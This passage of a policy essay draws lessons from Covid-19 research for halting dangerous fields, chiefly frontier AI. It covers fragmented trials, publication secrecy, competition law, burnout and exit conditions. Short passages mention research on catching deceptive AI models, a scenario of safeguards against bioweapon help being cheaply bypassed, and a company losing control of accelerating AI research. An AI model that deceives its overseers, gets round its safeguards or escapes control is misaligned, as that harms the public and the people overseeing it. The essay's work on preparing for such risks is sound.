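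During Covid-19, emergency status lowered the burden of proof for drugs. In an emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a drug that "may be effective" if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, a much lower standard than usual. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients, and in June it withdrew the authorisation. Officials in an emergency tend to require less evidence for what they expect to help and more for what they expect to be harmful, and both changes increase the harm an early mistake can do.

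### What Covid-19 did to medical research

Medical researchers turned to Covid-19 very quickly. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 683 trials in the first 100 days, with plans to enrol almost 400,000 people. Researchers register between 250 and 342 HIV trials a year, so they were starting Covid-19 trials at seven to ten times that rate.

Most trials of Covid-19 treatments produced little evidence that doctors could use. Janet Woodcock, who led the US government's work on Covid-19 treatments, said in 2020 that the FDA expected only about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients who all receive the same treatment) to yield data that doctors could act on, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul-Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System, Woodcock Says*. Many trials did not assign patients to treatments at random, so a drug could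 look effective merely because healthier patients had taken it. Many others were too small. In February 2021, Woodcock gave a similar figure, with only 5% of more than 400 trials under way worldwide both randomised and large enough (PharmTech, 2021).

Early drug trials typically aimed to recruit about 100 people, according to *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials*. Suppose that 10% of patients die with ordinary care and a drug lowers this to 8%. In a trial with 50 patients in each group, researchers would expect five deaths in one and four in the other, which could easily be chance. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

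$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.92)}{(0.10 - 0.08)^2} \approx 3{,}200 \text{ patients.}$$

One adequate trial therefore needs as many patients as 64 trials of 100 patients each. If the small trials all test the same drug and measure the same outcome, statisticians can partly make up for their size by combining the results. If they test 64 different drugs, hardly any of them will show whether its drug affects deaths.

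Other counts are less bleak. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* found that 29.9% of the trials it examined passed three tests of usefulness, including rigorous design and successful recruitment. But the recruitment test mostly compared a trial with its own target, so a trial that planned for 100 patients and recruited them could pass despite being far too small to detect a drop in deaths. The design test, which 56.2% of trials failed, was too strict. It required that neither doctors nor patients know who was getting which treatment, which, taken literally, would have failed even the most useful trial of the pandemic.

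That trial was RECOVERY, which began in British hospitals in March 2020. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* describes how it first assigned patients at random to one of four drugs or to usual care. The investigators could replace a drug as soon as it was clear whether it worked. They began recruiting nine days after submitting their plan. Hospitals had little time for research, so the investigators made enrolling patients as simple as possible, an approach that *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces to a heart attack trial of the 1980s. Doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, which saved time and mattered little because the main outcome was whether the patient died.

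By June, RECOVERY had shown that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among about 6,400 patients in the dexamethasone comparison, 22.9% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care. The benefit was greatest for patients on ventilators.

The small trials also started quickly, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference. Goossens, Derde and colleagues (2021), in *The European clinical research response to optimise treatment of patients with COVID-19*, attribute fast enrolment to structures that researchers had set up beforehand. In the United States, small trials often used up the available patients and clinical staff before larger, better ones could begin, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022). The foundation recommends networks of hospitals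 that are "kept warm" by running trials in normal times and can switch to a new disease.

Much of the redirected work also went unfinished. *External control arms* cites a survey of 516 randomised trials from the first 100 days, in which 30% never began recruiting and only 10% had reported results by mid-October 2020. By the following February, researchers had registered 2,814 randomised trials and published 283, according to *Challenges and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Trials* (2021), though some of the unpublished trials were still running.

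In March 2020 Britain's National Institute for Health Research stopped opening new hospital sites for most studies that were not about Covid-19. This helped the RECOVERY trial find staff and patients, but it delayed other research, including studies that might have helped people with other diseases. The harm from this delay is hard to measure, because lockdowns and crowded wards would have interrupted many of the other trials anyway.

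### What carries over to a dangerous field

A government that halts a dangerous field will probably also pay for a rush of safety research, which could be fragmented in the same way. Dozens of teams might each invent a method for catching deceptive AI models and test it on a different small model, so nobody could compare the results. It would be better to copy RECOVERY and test every promising method on the same models, in a programme already running before the emergency. The scarce resource would be access to frontier models and computing power or, in pathogen research, space in high-containment laboratories.

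Other lessons from Covid-19 do not transfer. The RECOVERY trial could count deaths after 28 days, whereas safety researchers have no agreed outcome they can measure within a month to learn whether a method works. Scientists were also eager to work on Covid-19, while a halt would require them to give up work they care about. A good trial helped patients everywhere even if other trials were badly run, but a halt can fail if a single laboratory keeps going. The Covid-19 response is therefore good evidence about how to spend emergency research money, but not about whether researchers will obey an order to stop.

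### Keeping results secret

Withholding a method can keep a danger from spreading if few people know it yet. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat two experiments with H5N1 flu in ferrets. But nobody had a workable system for giving those details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The following March, after the researchers revised their papers, the board recommended publishing both, and the journals printed them in full.

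Secrecy can also reveal the work it is meant to hide. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed that the Americans were building an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

Wasil and colleagues treat the publication and theft of AI model weights as almost the same problem, since a government can do little after either. In one of their scenarios, a company publishes a model with safeguards against making biological weapons, and within months someone finds a cheap way around them. Wasil and colleagues therefore favour prevention, including much stronger security. It makes little sense to forbid a company to publish weights that a foreign intelligence service could easily steal.

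Withholding results also slows the people working on defences. Early in the pandemic, small companies and research groups struggled to get current data on the virus and sometimes relied on misleading information, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. A publication limit would put safety researchers in the same position unless the government also gave approved outsiders quick access to the results.

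### Letting rivals slow down together

An AI company can pause its own work at any time, but agreeing with a competitor that both will pause may break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. American courts can award customers harmed by such an agreement three times their losses, so even a company that thinks it would win the case has a reason to avoid discussing a pause with competitors.

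Governments can permit competitors to cooperate in an emergency. In July 2020 the US Justice Department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for Covid-19. The companies had promised not to exchange information about prices.

That was an easy case, because the companies wanted to produce more. A slowdown would require companies to agree to produce less, which competition law is meant to prevent. The companies most eager to agree may be those with a lead to protect, and they could choose standards that they already meet and newcomers cannot afford. If governments permit such agreements, officials should attend the meetings, publish the terms and set an expiry date. The agreements should cover only safety measures and the pace of dangerous work.

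Companies may not need emergency permission to agree to slow down. A legislature could pass a narrow exemption for such agreements in the ordinary way, or make them unnecessary by ordering every company to wait 60 days between models. The case for emergency permission is strongest when companies are ready to slow down now and a law binding all of them is still a year or more away.

### Deciding quickly

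Officials save time in an emergency by consulting fewer people and dropping steps from a review. The RECOVERY trial shows that research can still be good when this happens. Its investigators cut paperwork but kept random assignment and a large number of patients, the two features most important for a reliable answer.

Hurried officials can also settle on one solution too early. American officials reasonably gave priority at first to treatments for hospital patients, but developers of drugs for mild cases then struggled to find out how to get them tested. The Reagan-Udall Foundation also found that officials treated drugs as a stopgap until vaccines arrived, although vaccines were unlikely to eradicate the virus. The 2025 US order that halted some research, including work on tuberculosis, is another example.

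AI emergencies could leave even less time. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* warns that a malfunction could spread through networks within minutes and might at first look like an ordinary outage. Officials would then have to act before they knew what was happening. Wasil and colleagues propose that if AI research begins to accelerate out of control, the government should spend the first 48 hours halting work on the dangerous system, securing its weights and gathering experts. These first steps are sensible partly because officials can undo them if the alarm is false. Possible later measures, such as nationalising AI development, are much harder to undo, so the government should consult more widely before taking them.

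### Working as if the emergency will be short

People who believe they face an emergency change their own habits as well as the rules. Anna Salamon offers them two principles in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, which is mainly about AI.

First, the time scale matters. Someone can get more done today by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, or by calling in favours, but all of these reduce what they can do later. Skipping a night's sleep may help with a problem that will be over in five hours, but it won't help someone get more done over a year.

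It also matters how well people know what to do. When they don't know the remedy, they should usually protect their general abilities, such as scientific knowledge, practice at working in groups and trust in each other's word.

Both principles advise against exhausting people in a long emergency that nobody understands well. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, then burns out and leaves the field, while another works 35 hours a week and stays. The first works 3,000 hours in total. The second passes that total after nearly 21 months and reaches 8,750 hours after five years. The first schedule therefore produces more work only if the emergency ends in less than 21 months. Even then, the extra hours achieve nothing if the project is misguided, and a tired researcher is less likely to notice the problem.

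The most serious disagreement in the comments comes from a reader writing as Buck, who tentatively suggests that a high rate of burnout may be worth accepting. In his view, some people are good enough for an AI safety job only if they work obsessively, so they must either work 60 hours a week or go without the job. For them, trying it and risking burnout could be the best bet, especially if many more people will want to do the work later, which would make an hour of work today worth more than an hour in five years.

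Salamon accepts that this would be right if a single engineering project were going to settle the matter within a year or two, but she doubts that one will. People usually become more useful with experience, and she recalls telling herself in 2009 that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because after that the field would hardly need her. She points out that someone who barely qualifies for a job adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's. She thinks the field most needs people who notice when a plan has stopped making sense.

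Buck's argument has become somewhat stronger since 2022, because several serious forecasts now put the critical period within 21 months. But these forecasts affect only the first principle. The second principle applies as much as it did in 2022, because people still disagree about which safety work will succeed.

A government can make the same mistake with a whole field. If it moved every capable AI researcher to one favoured safety method and that method failed, few people would know any other. Salamon also reports hearing managers use the emergency as a reason not to fix poor working conditions. That might be defensible for two weeks, but it is a bad policy for a programme that may last ten years.

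### Preparing without declaring

A government can prepare for an emergency without declaring one, by paying for plans, training and rehearsals from its ordinary budget. These are worth having even if experts disagree about how likely the danger is.

Wasil and colleagues examined how ready the US government was for three AI emergencies: AI research that accelerates until a company loses control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons. They asked whether officials would detect each threat, whether the warning would reach someone senior, and whether that person could respond.

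They found gaps at every stage. A company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to report it. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research threatens national security. Plans for specific AI emergencies were largely missing.

The proposed remedies are mostly cheap. They include regular interviews with company researchers, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors based inside companies, and a small office to forecast dangerous capabilities. Officials would also write plans that specify when to act and whom to call, and test them in drills.

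Wasil and colleagues' proposal to strengthen reporting duties has become more urgent since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed them. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators who would do much the same job as the inspectors.

Drills are especially valuable for shutdowns because they reveal problems that planning alone misses. A rehearsal months before the export controls of June 2026 would probably have exposed Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality. Officials could also rehearse switching a system back on, which they will have to do after any false alarm.

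Emergency response teams are hard to maintain because capable people do not want to wait around for a disaster. *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), which Gavin Leech co-wrote after a volunteer research effort on Covid-19, proposes a reserve of 30 to 50 people who keep their ordinary jobs and train together for 7 to 14 days a year. Each would need at least a 90% chance of being able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. Forty reservists training for ten days each would use 400 working days a year, about the same as two full-time employees.

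The proposal calls for a clear trigger for activating the reserve but is inconsistent about how high to set it. It recommends a relatively low risk threshold in one place and a high bar for activation in another. A low threshold makes sense for starting to monitor a situation, but pulling 40 people out of their jobs warrants a high one. *Sentinel Funding Memo*, a later plan, separates the two tasks by having a team of forecasters decide when to alert a second team of responders.

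Funding has also been a problem. A later request on Manifund's *ALERT* page asked a few people for 20,000 to 50,000 dollars each, and noted that earlier projects had tried and failed to get a large budget. Preparation often has this problem, because funders who rank projects by visible results will see none from a reserve in a year without an emergency.

Preparation can also make it easier to declare an emergency when there isn't one. An office that exists to find AI emergencies has an incentive to find them, and a rehearsed shutdown is tempting to use. This risk is a reason to have one body raise the alarm and another decide how to respond. It doesn't count for much against preparing, since an unprepared government would have to improvise the same measures with less thought.

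### How a halt ends

RECOVERY's investigators could drop a drug when the evidence showed that it worked or that it didn't. A halt needs an exit condition of the same kind, which people agree on before they know who will like the result. Each of the five changes could end separately:

| Change | What would restore the normal rule |
|---|---|
| Researchers must prove safety | Independent tests show that safeguards keep the risk below a stated ceiling |
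| Money and staff move to the danger | The extra projects no longer do better than others in ordinary competition for funds |
| Limits on publication | A good defence exists, or the method is already widely known |
| Rivals may slow down together | A rule binds every company |
| Faster decisions | A normal review would finish in time |

The halt should end if researchers show that the danger was never real, or that they can contain it. It may also have to end if a group outside the halt takes the dangerous step and publishes the method. Stopping everyone else may then achieve little, and the researchers who had to stop might be more useful working on defences.

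The condition must be achievable. If testers try to break a safeguard $n$ times and never succeed, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. The result also covers only the kinds of attack they tried. Demanding direct proof of a one-in-a-million failure rate may therefore amount to a permanent ban, which a government should impose openly and through ordinary law if it wants one.

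Ending a halt on a fixed date is easier to check than ending it on a finding that safeguards work, but it gives people less reason to solve the problem. Companies could spend the time buying chips and planning to race ahead on the day the halt ends. Requiring a finding gives them a reason to pay for safety research, but also a reason to exaggerate its success, so assessors with no stake in the answer should judge it. Using both is probably best. The halt would end when the safeguards pass, and would otherwise lapse on a fixed date unless the government gave new reasons to continue it.

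If a halt has no exit condition, researchers have to guess how long it will last. A doctoral student with three years of funding can wait out a seven-month halt like the one in 1974, but has to change subject if the halt may last indefinitely. An established professor can wait longer, but not without staff. The people who leave take the skills needed to judge whether the work has become safe, which makes it harder to end the halt properly.

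Rival groups respond to the same uncertainty. Those outside the halt can recruit the people who leave, while those inside may rename their work so that it falls outside the definition, or continue in secret. The usual penalty for evasion is losing a grant or licence, which deters a laboratory that expects to need one again next year much more than one that expects never to be allowed to resume.
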